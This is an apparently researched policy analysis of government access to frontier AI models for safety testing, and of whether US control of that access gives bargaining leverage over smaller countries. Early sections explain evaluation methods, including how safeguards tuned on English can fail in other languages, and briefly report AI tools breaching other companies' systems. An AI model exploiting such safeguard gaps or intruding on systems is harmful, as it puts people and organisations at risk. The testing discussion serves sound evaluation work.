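# US Access to Frontier AI Labs as Bargaining Power in Safety Cooperation, and What Smaller Countries Can Offer in Return

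## How governments come to test frontier AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. The best-known labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are American or belong to American companies. People use their models all over the world, and since 2023 several governments have set up public institutes to test the models instead of relying on the companies' claims about them. These institutes mostly see only what a lab agrees to show them, and the US government has more influence over the labs than any other government. American officials may therefore have something to bargain with when they deal with other countries on AI safety.

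### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Evaluators have to decide what a test is for before they build it, which is the first agreed principle in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI). The purpose affects how they run the model. Testers who want to know the worst a model could do use careful prompts and extra tools to get its best possible performance, which evaluators call elicitation, while those who want to know how it serves the public leave it in its ordinary settings. The two methods can give very different results for the same model, so a score from one is poor evidence about what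 the other would show.

Hacking is the usual example of a dangerous capability. To test for it, an evaluator builds a practice network with known weaknesses, has the model attack it, and records how far the model gets without human help. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the Trump administration settled the details of such tests days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

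An evaluator might test a safeguard by asking the model for help making a poison, first in English and then in Korean or Swahili, and counting the refusals in each language. AISI notes that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. A filter tuned mainly on English can let through content in another language that it would catch in English.

Everyday behaviour needs a different sort of test. Suppose a hospital runs a booking assistant on top of a frontier model. The evaluator puts several hundred realistic conversations through it and checks whether patients end up with the right appointments and whether the assistant made anything up. This tests the whole product, including the hospital's instructions and database, and not just the underlying model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has written guidance on this kind of work. According to the AI Security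 Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to build realistic test environments and how to choose measures that capture the steps a system took as well as the outcome.

### Levels of access

What an evaluator can learn about a model depends on their level of access. The lowest level is the public product, a chatbot or app open to anyone. This is enough to show how the model responds to ordinary users with every filter in place. But evaluators must work within the usage limits of a normal account and usually cannot see the instructions the company places before each conversation. The company may also replace the model with a newer one during testing.

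A programming interface lets the tester's own software send requests to the model on the company's servers. The tester can choose a particular version, fix many of its settings, ask the same question a thousand times and count how often the answer changes. The tester can then calculate margins of error, and a second team can repeat the test. The tester can also connect the model to tools, such as a command line, and measure what it does when it takes a long series of actions by itself.

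Early access is permission to test a model before its general release. The findings arrive while the lab can still fix a fault or postpone the launch, and while a government can still warn its banks and hospitals. Early access does not necessarily allow deeper testing, since the tester may well use the same programming interface that paying customers will use a month later. CAISI, the US government's testing centre at the standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

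With any of these, a refusal is hard to interpret. If a model declines to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. A version with reduced safeguards removes most of that ambiguity. The tester can measure the capability itself and learn how much harm would follow if someone bypassed the public version's safeguards. NIST reports that labs frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's agreements with the labs also support testing in classified settings. Because these versions are sensitive, labs have good reason to be selective about who receives them.

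The highest level of access is to the weights, the numbers that are fixed by training and in effect are the model. A tester who has them can run the model on private machines, so the lab never sees the questions. The tester can also inspect the calculations inside the model, or retrain it to find out how easily the safeguards can be removed. Nobody can revoke this access later. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models, but developers of open-weight models publish theirs for anyone with enough computing power to use. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI has since assessed that model, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (2026) records.

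### Why access is mostly voluntary

A government needs the lab's consent to get more access to a closed model than the public product and commercial API provide. No US federal law requires a lab to submit a model for testing. The European Union is the main exception among the governments that cooperate on testing, because its AI Act empowers the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

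President Donald Trump set the American rules in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which he signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also work with the government to choose those partners. The order explicitly bars reading it as authority for compulsory licensing or approval.

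How voluntary this is in practice is open to dispute. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but points out that it sets up NSA benchmarks and a review window managed by the government. Outsiders have had trouble judging the terms because the White House finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early December, six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that these pledges are also voluntary, though the president's AI task force agreed the dates with the companies.

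The MONITOR Act bill would forbid the release of an advanced model without approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think it would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. This is a newsletter's interpretation, not a legal finding, but it is plausible. A lab that sells to federal agencies and knows Congress is drafting stricter rules has reasons to agree to a request it could lawfully refuse.

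A foreign institute is therefore in a three-party negotiation. The lab controls access to the model, the US government can press the lab, and the foreign institute has an arrangement with the lab but no part in the lab's dealings with the US government. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked labs not to share unreleased models with AISI and had then withdrawn the request. If the report is right, the administration acted through a request to the companies rather than to the British government.

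The lab also has a say in who gets access. It has customers abroad and may want a foreign institute's findings for its own purposes. A country seeking access therefore has to satisfy both the lab and the US government, and an offer that interests one may mean little to the other. For example, useful test results in a language the lab has neglected might interest its engineers but not an American trade official.

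### The institutes and the Network

The British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. The aim, as TIME reported a year later, was to give the two governments their own technical capacity to judge the most advanced models. The American institute signed its first formal access agreements in August 2024. These were memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. The institute already planned to work closely with its British partner on the safety feedback it gave the two companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024).

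Those first agreements changed under the next president. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST said the parties had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

Cooperation among more than two governments began with a statement of intent at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed, and held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. American officials played a large role in the network, and the US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the meeting. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts that two months earlier, the US commerce secretary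 and secretary of state had announced that Kenya would be the last member for the time being, although Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and looked like candidates. Members brought to the meeting the findings of a first joint testing exercise, in which several of them ran a shared evaluation and compared results.

Then the word "safety" began to disappear. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a change that UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) took as a sign of its focus on national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI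 safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treated the decision as part of a pattern. (NIST has since renamed CAISI once more, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and the abbreviation with CAISSI. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, describes the presidential order that brought in the new vocabulary. The older abbreviation is still common.)

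The network narrowed its mandate when it changed its name. Its founding mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. According to a NIST fact sheet, the launch included a joint statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. Since December 2025, the network's stated focus has been how to design, run and report tests so that others can compare the results. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presents this focus as a way to keep pace with the technology.

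Much of the practical work continued. The same ten members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, for independent evaluators. Governments can agree on how to measure a risk without agreeing on how much of it to tolerate. That probably makes it easier for countries with very different views on regulation to stay in the Network, but it also makes the Network less suited to deciding what to do about a bad result.

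The British and American accounts of the San Diego talks differ in tone. AISI wrote of building trust and supporting confident adoption of AI across borders. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the centre will continue to advocate for US interests. CAISI's standing instructions, as set out by NIST, are more explicit and include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and securing US dominance of international standards.

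Every member of the Network presumably pursues its own interests there, so none of this is improper. The US government has said it would like other countries to regulate American products lightly, support American technical standards, and help limit the influence of authoritarian states. Some of those countries want to test models that American labs hold. Does control over access let the United States obtain such things from its partners, and what do the partners have that the United States wants?

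## What each country brings to joint testing

The United States brings two major assets to joint testing, and they are easy to confuse. The first is proximity to the labs, which lets American officials get hold of models. The second is testing capacity, meaning the people, money and computers needed to learn something from a model. No government is closer to the labs than the United States, but its civilian testing centre has much less testing capacity than Britain's.

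### American proximity to the labs

That centre, CAISI, works through voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that earlier partnerships had been renegotiated. It did not name the companies in those partnerships, but they are almost certainly OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed agreements in 2024. If so, CAISI has agreements with the three best-known labs and two of their large American rivals.

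CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by that month, and it also gets help with them from other parts of the government. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies who work on AI and national security, and evaluators from those agencies can join a test. This gives CAISI access to weapons and intelligence experts, whom a small standards office would struggle to hire.

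Outsiders know little about the terms. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed the section describing the three new agreements from its website and gave no reason. A foreign official who wants to know what the labs have promised CAISI will probably have to ask CAISI or the labs.

In June, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opened a second channel and put other agencies in charge of it. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the agency that protects civilian networks and infrastructure) 60 days to design the scheme. They had to consult several others, including the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not name CAISI.

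A developer can ask for a ruling on whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. If the developer then gives the government access, the terms protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.

The window of up to 30 days ends before release to the "trusted partners", which can be well before release to the public. Suppose a lab plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 March. Officials could have it from 30 January, and ordinary customers might not see it until April. The order does not mention foreign governments or their testing institutes. A foreign institute might count as a trusted partner, in which case American officials would have a say in choosing it. But the order describes early access for these partners as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical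 infrastructure, and its examples of infrastructure operators who need help are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A ministry in Nairobi or Seoul would not easily fit that description.

The order's threshold also depends only on hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but unusually good at helping culture a pathogen would fall outside it, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's own agreements to test it early. NIST gives CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A partner may need to deal with the NSA about one risk and CAISI about another.

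### American capacity to test

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because its money comes from two sources. According to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the year, including $55 million for AI work, of which $10 million was for CAISI. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer adds half the loan to the appropriation to get about $15 million a year.

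Transformer also reported that the British institute, AISI, had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding claim holds up. In its research spending plans, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT (2025), put AISI's budget at £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026. At that rate, £66 million is about $89 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million, and £60 million is about $80 million, or 5.4 times. The Associated Press later wrote that CAISI's budget was about one-eighth of AISI's because it counted only the $10 million appropriation.

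The claim about staff is harder to check because DSIT's plans list funding but not headcount. Six times the money for three times the people would mean that AISI spends about twice as much per employee, which is plausible because it also awards research grants. But the figure comes from only one publication, so a negotiator who needs it should ask both institutes.

The gap in money does not necessarily produce a gap in findings. Labs publish a system card or model card with each major model, describing how they and others tested it. According to Transformer, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This is decent evidence that AISI does useful work for the labs, but weaker evidence that CAISI does not, because CAISI may report its findings privately, and nobody would publish the results of a classified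 test. Transformer also describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan, which is very close to what Britain already spends. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million, and that the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported it. Obernolte withdrew it because it was too early to know what CAISI would need. According to Transformer, the bill would give the centre $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. American testing capacity is scarce now, but a partner should be careful about basing a ten-year plan on the assumption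 that it will stay scarce.

### CAISI's difficulties in 2026

CAISI changed leaders repeatedly during the year. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that he was pushed out after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and left in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director, and in early November the centre still had no permanent head.

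In June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the executive order (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Members of both parties objected, for somewhat different reasons. In a letter to two White House officials, Republican senator Ted Budd argued that CAISI's public reports on security flaws in Chinese models helped American businesses avoid them, and asked the officials to let it publish as far as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

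Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained in an August letter to the commerce secretary that CAISI's recent reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although CAISI was supposed to study them under the AI Action Plan (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked why the centre had lost two leaders. He was inconsistent about the departure of the second, Fall, writing in one passage that Fall "resigned" and in another that public reporting indicates the White House ousted him.

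Did CAISI start publishing again? An Associated Press story of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), states that it had stopped publishing its research. That is too sweeping. On its news page NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, followed by a joint assessment with AISI and then an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. It also lists guidance on how to prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model, compared with what the same person could do without it. ("SI" is the administration's "super intelligence", as in CAISSI, the centre's current official name.)

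So public reporting either resumed or never entirely stopped, but the model assessments since June cover only Chinese open-weight models. The June instruction may not be why American models are missing. The centre tests them often but seems to have published little about them even before the pause. The only report on the list about a pre-release test is a joint one with the British, from when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. This makes a private arrangement to share results on American models more valuable to a partner, since the public reports are unlikely to supply them.

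Foreign officials may also have been unsure whom to call. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would start reporting to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report to the White House informally.

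Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both may be right. Transformer found that CAISI had only a marginal role in the year's biggest decisions about who could use new American models, so a link to the people who made those decisions would make a promise from CAISI worth more, but also easier for those people to withdraw.

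### What Britain has, and what it gives away

AISI's testing capacity is growing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October, equal to two years of its planned budget. In the same package, the government put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits cost the companies less than their face value and bring them goodwill. Still, they evidently think a relationship with British researchers is worth paying something for.

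The institute also has good connections inside government. Transformer notes that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and that its interim director in 2025 came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The UK also has a new AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which DSIT lists among its achievements for 2025/26, but it is unclear how much of it AISI can use.

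Britain's weak point is that it depends on models made by others. AISI cannot compel labs to provide them, and its early access was interrupted for some weeks in autumn 2026 at the White House's request. Once access had resumed, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" of testing the latest models but would not promise that access would last (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

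AISI gives away much of what it builds, including its best-known product, Inspect, which is software for running evaluations. A test written in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a method for giving them to the model (which may include tools such as a command line), and a rule for scoring the answers. Because these parts are separate from the model, a team in Canada can run a test written by a team in Singapore on a different model and score it in the same way. Without shared software like this, two institutes can easily get different results because of small differences in their software and spend weeks finding out why.

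In November 2024, AISI followed Inspect with Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. Its more recent tools address practical problems in testing AI agents, which can produce very long records of what they did. AISI offers Transect to help evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record, and optstop to avoid wasting computing power on unnecessary test runs.

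On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further and promised to open AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), AISI will also publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. It is too early to know what the offer includes. Advice and training would be easy to provide, but letting foreign testers work on an unreleased model would be much harder because the lab would have to agree.

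Britain can't charge for Inspect because anyone can download it, but sharing it does bring influence. If most institutes write their tests in Inspect, AISI will have a large say in how everyone measures AI systems. Inspect also saves a smaller country a lot of money, since a new institute can start with working software and spend its budget on the content of its tests. A smaller country would be unwise to offer its partners another general-purpose testing tool, because they already have one.

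### The inventory

The table lists these holdings alongside those of the other Network members. "Unknown" means the negotiator still needs a reliable answer, ideally from the partner itself, not that the holding is zero. "None leading" means a country has no lab among the world's leaders, though it may well have companies that train models.

| Member | Home labs | Early access | Staff | Yearly budget | Computing power | Classified expertise | Legal powers | Languages or sector knowledge |
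|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind's parent company and others | Voluntary agreements, plus the window of up to 30 days | CAISI: unknown; reportedly under a third of AISI's | CAISI: $10m, or about $15m with the loan | CAISI's share unknown | NSA benchmarks; TRAINS Taskforce | No general power to require tests | English; cyber, biological and chemical risks |
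| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind is in London but American-owned | Voluntary; interrupted and restored in autumn 2026 | AISI: unknown; reportedly over three times CAISI's | AISI: £60m planned for 2026/27, before the extra £120m | Isambard-AI; AISI's share unknown | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre | AISI has none | English; cyber and biological risks |
| European Union | None leading; Mistral AI in France | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Commission can request access under the AI Act | 24 official languages |
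| France | None leading; Mistral AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Through the EU; national powers unknown | French |
| Japan | None leading | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Japanese |
| South Korea | None leading | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Korean |
| Singapore | None leading | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil; testing of finished products |
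| Canada | None leading; Cohere | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | English and French |
| Australia | None leading | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | English |
| Kenya | None leading | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Swahili and English |

Among the unknowns, Japan's exact headcount would matter less to Kenya's negotiators than whether Japan already has early access to an American model. If it does, a lab has been willing to give such access to a country other than Britain, and the negotiators could ask what Japan offered in return.

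### What counts in a bargain

An asset gives a country bargaining power only if the other side lacks it and wants it. Many impressive assets meet only one of these conditions, so a country with many assets in the table does not necessarily have a strong bargaining position.

A smaller partner might spend three years building a good general test of whether models can break into networks, then offer it to the United States. American officials want to know about hacking, but the NSA has its own classified benchmarks and AISI tests for it too, so the offer would fill no obvious gap. The same test might be very valuable to another small institute that has nothing like it.

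Language knowledge can fail in the opposite way. CAISI may well have nobody who can judge whether a model gives sound medical advice in Swahili, but American officials may not care about that gap. A partner would have to connect the offer to something they have said they want. One promising candidate comes from a March 2026 presentation, in which NIST (2026) listed among CAISI's focus areas to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". A Kenyan hospital is unlikely to adopt an American model that gets doses wrong in Swahili, so the offer fits this aim if the partner presents it as help in finding and fixing such faults. If the partner presents the same test as a first step towards regulating American products, it conflicts with CAISI's instructions to oppose burdensome foreign rules.

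British testing capacity passes more easily. CAISI is short of money, and its joint assessment with AISI of a Chinese model in July suggests that it welcomes the help, at least on that subject. The labs seem to want AISI's help too, since they credit it with finding vulnerabilities. But the White House was still willing to interrupt AISI's access. A partner should therefore list separately what the technical staff, the White House and the labs each want, because an asset that only the technical staff value may not protect the partner's access if more senior officials decide to cut it.

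A country's bargaining power also depends on who else can offer the same thing. France and Canada both have French-speaking testers, so each can partly replace the other, and neither could ask for much in return for French alone. French-speaking testers who also know how a country's hospitals work and have permission to use realistic patient records would have far fewer competitors.

Legal powers such as the EU's right to request access are a source of pressure rather than a contribution to joint work. That right is valuable to the EU when a lab would rather not cooperate, and the other side wants to keep it from being used.

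## How to judge whether control of access gives leverage

The US government may be able to keep an unreleased model away from a foreign institute just by asking the lab not to share it. But a government with a lot of power to deny access can still have very little leverage, which is the ability to obtain a concession because the other side would lose more if there were no deal.

### From denial to leverage

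Denying access gives leverage only if someone asks for a concession, the partner values access more than that concession, and the partner believes that access depends on its answer.

Suppose a country plans to require local safety tests before its hospitals can buy any AI system, including American ones. Its institute has early access to American models. Then American officials, worried about leaks, ask the labs to stop sharing unreleased models with foreigners. The institute loses its early access, but the United States gains no concession because it didn't ask for one.

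If the officials offer to restore access in return for the health ministry dropping the hospital rule, they are trying to use access as leverage. The ministry will refuse if it values the rule more than a few weeks' head start on testing. Even a ministry willing to drop the rule needs reason to believe that access would return if it agreed and not otherwise.

In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, the economist Muthoo (2000) advises negotiators to ignore threats and promises that the other side would not carry out when the time came. The advice about promises matters most to countries that have no early access to lose, because they have to judge whether an American offer would survive a change of staff or policy. CAISI had several heads in 2026 alone.

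### Three accounts of dependence

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how Nazi Germany gained influence over its smaller trading partners in south-eastern Europe. Trade with Bulgaria was a small part of Germany's total but a very large part of Bulgaria's, so an interruption would hurt Bulgaria far more. This power is greatest when the smaller country would struggle to find other buyers and suppliers. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, applies Hirschman's ideas to the present and counts America's large market and lead in high technology as sources of leverage for President Trump.

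Hirschman's account implies that the United States will have the most influence over a partner whose testing institute does its best work on unreleased American models, and much less over one whose institute mainly tests finished products on sale in its own country.

*International Power* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, measures dependence between two countries by comparing how much each relies on imports from the other, with more weight on goods that are hard to replace. Trade figures would miss most of the dependence that matters here, because institutes get early access through agreements with labs and don't buy it. A negotiator would learn more by asking the institute's testers which findings they could not have obtained without that access.

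Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes two kinds of dependence. A country is sensitive if a change abroad hurts it before it has had time to react, and vulnerable if the change still hurts after it has done what it can to adjust. An institute that loses early access may have to abandon a half-finished study, which does real harm. But if it is doing equally useful work on released models six months later, it was sensitive and not very vulnerable, and a threat to cut it off again shouldn't worry it much. Keohane and Nye also warned that control over resources does not always bring equal control over outcomes, because much of the advantage can be lost in bargaining.

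Both of these accounts mainly concern pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, examine whole networks, such as the internet or the SWIFT system that banks use to exchange payment instructions. Businesses tend to gather around a few central hubs because that is cheaper and more convenient. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out, which they call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect, respectively. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a bargaining advantage.

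According to Farrell and Newman, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. In one of their two cases, the United States and its allies could require SWIFT to hand over information and to cut countries off. In the other, the United States could require internet companies to hand over information, but it had no institutions for requiring them to shut other states out.

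Early access to models looks more like the internet case. The leading labs are under American jurisdiction, but the executive order of June 2026 relies on their voluntary cooperation. On this theory, the United States should find it easier to get information from the labs than to make them exclude others. The interruption of British access in autumn 2026 suggests that an informal request can sometimes have the same effect as an order. The information advantage also matters in itself, because American officials who have tested an unreleased model know what a partner would be missing, while the partner has to guess.

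Farrell and Newman disagree with Keohane and Nye about whether dependence lasts. By their account, Keohane and Nye expected other hubs to develop and the imbalance to shrink, but Farrell and Newman think networks become more lopsided as they grow. For model access, a lot depends on what counts as another hub. A partner that falls out with OpenAI can turn to Anthropic, but that doesn't help if the US government has asked both companies to refuse. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights is an alternative for some kinds of testing, because the US government can't ask it to stop sharing.

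### How model access differs from trade and payments

Banks join SWIFT because other banks use it. It linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A bank that lost its connection would lose its usual way of dealing with nearly all of them. An institute that loses early access to one model can still test others, and those tests are about as useful as before, except in joint testing exercises, where results are easier to compare if everyone has tested the same model.

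Farrell and Newman note that their theory probably doesn't apply to commodities that have many suppliers and need no network. Frontier models only partly fit that description. They have very few suppliers, but an institute can test one usefully even if no other institute does.

Being refused early access also matters less once the lab releases the model, because an institute can then test the public version. It still loses the head start, and perhaps the chance to test a version with reduced safeguards. If the lab never releases the model, the institute has no public version to test. A country cut off from payments, by contrast, suffers more as the weeks pass.

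Early access for testers should also be judged separately from ordinary access for customers. Losing the American models that its companies and ministries use every day would hurt a country far more than losing a testing arrangement, but it would also cost the labs revenue. A threat to withhold one kind of access is not necessarily a threat to withhold the other.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States and a smaller partner could test a model together and the results would be worth 10 to them in total. Without an agreement, the United States's fallback would be testing worth 6, and the partner's would be testing worth 2. Cooperation creates a surplus of 2, and the two governments have to agree on how to divide it.

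In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) proposed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. For example, the parties should never settle for a deal if another would make both better off, and they should gain equally if their positions are symmetrical. He proved that the only rule meeting all his conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. If the parties can pay each other in something like money, this rule gives each its fallback plus half the surplus, which is 7 for the United States and 3 for the partner.

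If the two sides planned to split the gains evenly at 5 each, a breakdown in talks would leave the partner 3 worse off and the United States 1 better off. This gives American negotiators the leverage to ask for more, up to the point where both sides would lose equally from a breakdown, which is 7 for the United States and 3 for the partner.

| Situation | Total value | US fallback | Partner's fallback | US gets | Partner gets |
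|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Partner adds a speciality | 13 | 6 | 2 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Partner also improves its fallback | 13 | 6 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Partner adds a speciality, but the US learns to do it alone | 13 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 3 |

A speciality that raises the total to 13 gives each side 1.5 more, so the United States has reason to welcome it. If the partner then raises its fallback from 2 to 4, it gains 1 and the United States loses 1. American officials may like that less, but they have no obvious way to object to a country improving its own testing.

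The last row shows the risk for a partner that hands over its speciality. If American testers can then do the same work without its help, the US fallback rises to 9 and the partner is back at 3. A team that keeps writing new test questions is harder to replace than a finished set, which is easy to copy.

The main assumption is that the two sides can divide the gains freely, but governments often can't. A lab either gives an institute a model before launch or it doesn't, so a government can't offer 1.5 units of access. Governments may be able to make up the difference in other ways, such as staff time, money or support for a technical standard, but some of these will be politically impossible.

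Nash gives an example in which Bill and Jack swap small possessions and have no money. Under the rule, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on the example's scale and Jack gains 5. If those numbers were amounts of money and Bill could also pay cash, they would swap slightly different goods and gain 9 each. Two governments that can trade only access for test results may end up with a similarly uneven deal.

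The rule also assumes that the parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about what the other wants. None of these can safely be assumed here. A partner that has not seen the model can't be sure what access is worth, and American officials may not know how good the partner's testers are.

Another objection is that fallbacks don't always matter. Muthoo gives the example of a seller who would get £60,000 for a house from one buyer and has a fixed offer of £59,000 from another. The lower offer is useless, because everyone knows the seller wouldn't take it. Only an offer above £60,000 would raise the price.

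In the first row of the table, this principle would give the United States 6 and the partner 4. An even split would give each side 5, which is less than the American fallback of 6, so the partner has to offer the United States 6 but no more. If the total were 13, each side would get 6.5, and raising the partner's fallback from 2 to 4 would not change the split.

The right calculation depends on the kind of fallback. Muthoo's principle covers options that a party can take only by ending the talks for good, but benefits that continue while the parties disagree do affect the outcome. An institute can keep testing public and open-weight models during a negotiation, so the figures in the table are a reasonable guide for that work. An exclusive deal with another country is more like the rival offer for the house, and would affect the outcome only if it were worth more than the deal the partner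 already expects.

### Labs, shared findings and substitutes

The example has two parties, but a real negotiation also involves the lab. Although Nash's conditions extend to larger groups, Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that economists have no standard model of how three or more parties would reach a result by bargaining. So it would be unwise to rely heavily on a calculation that includes the lab.

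Labs probably have an interest in giving AISI access, since they already seem to value its testing and also want foreign customers. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a bigger market brings labs more customers and higher prices, and that cutting off a country costs them more if it uses their models heavily. The essay doesn't measure these effects, but its reasoning seems right, and a government that has tested a model may be more willing to buy it.

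A small market may not be enough, though. The policy writer Anton Leicht warns that labs may not bother to offer all their products in a country without a strong industry that uses AI, especially if complying with the country's rules is expensive.

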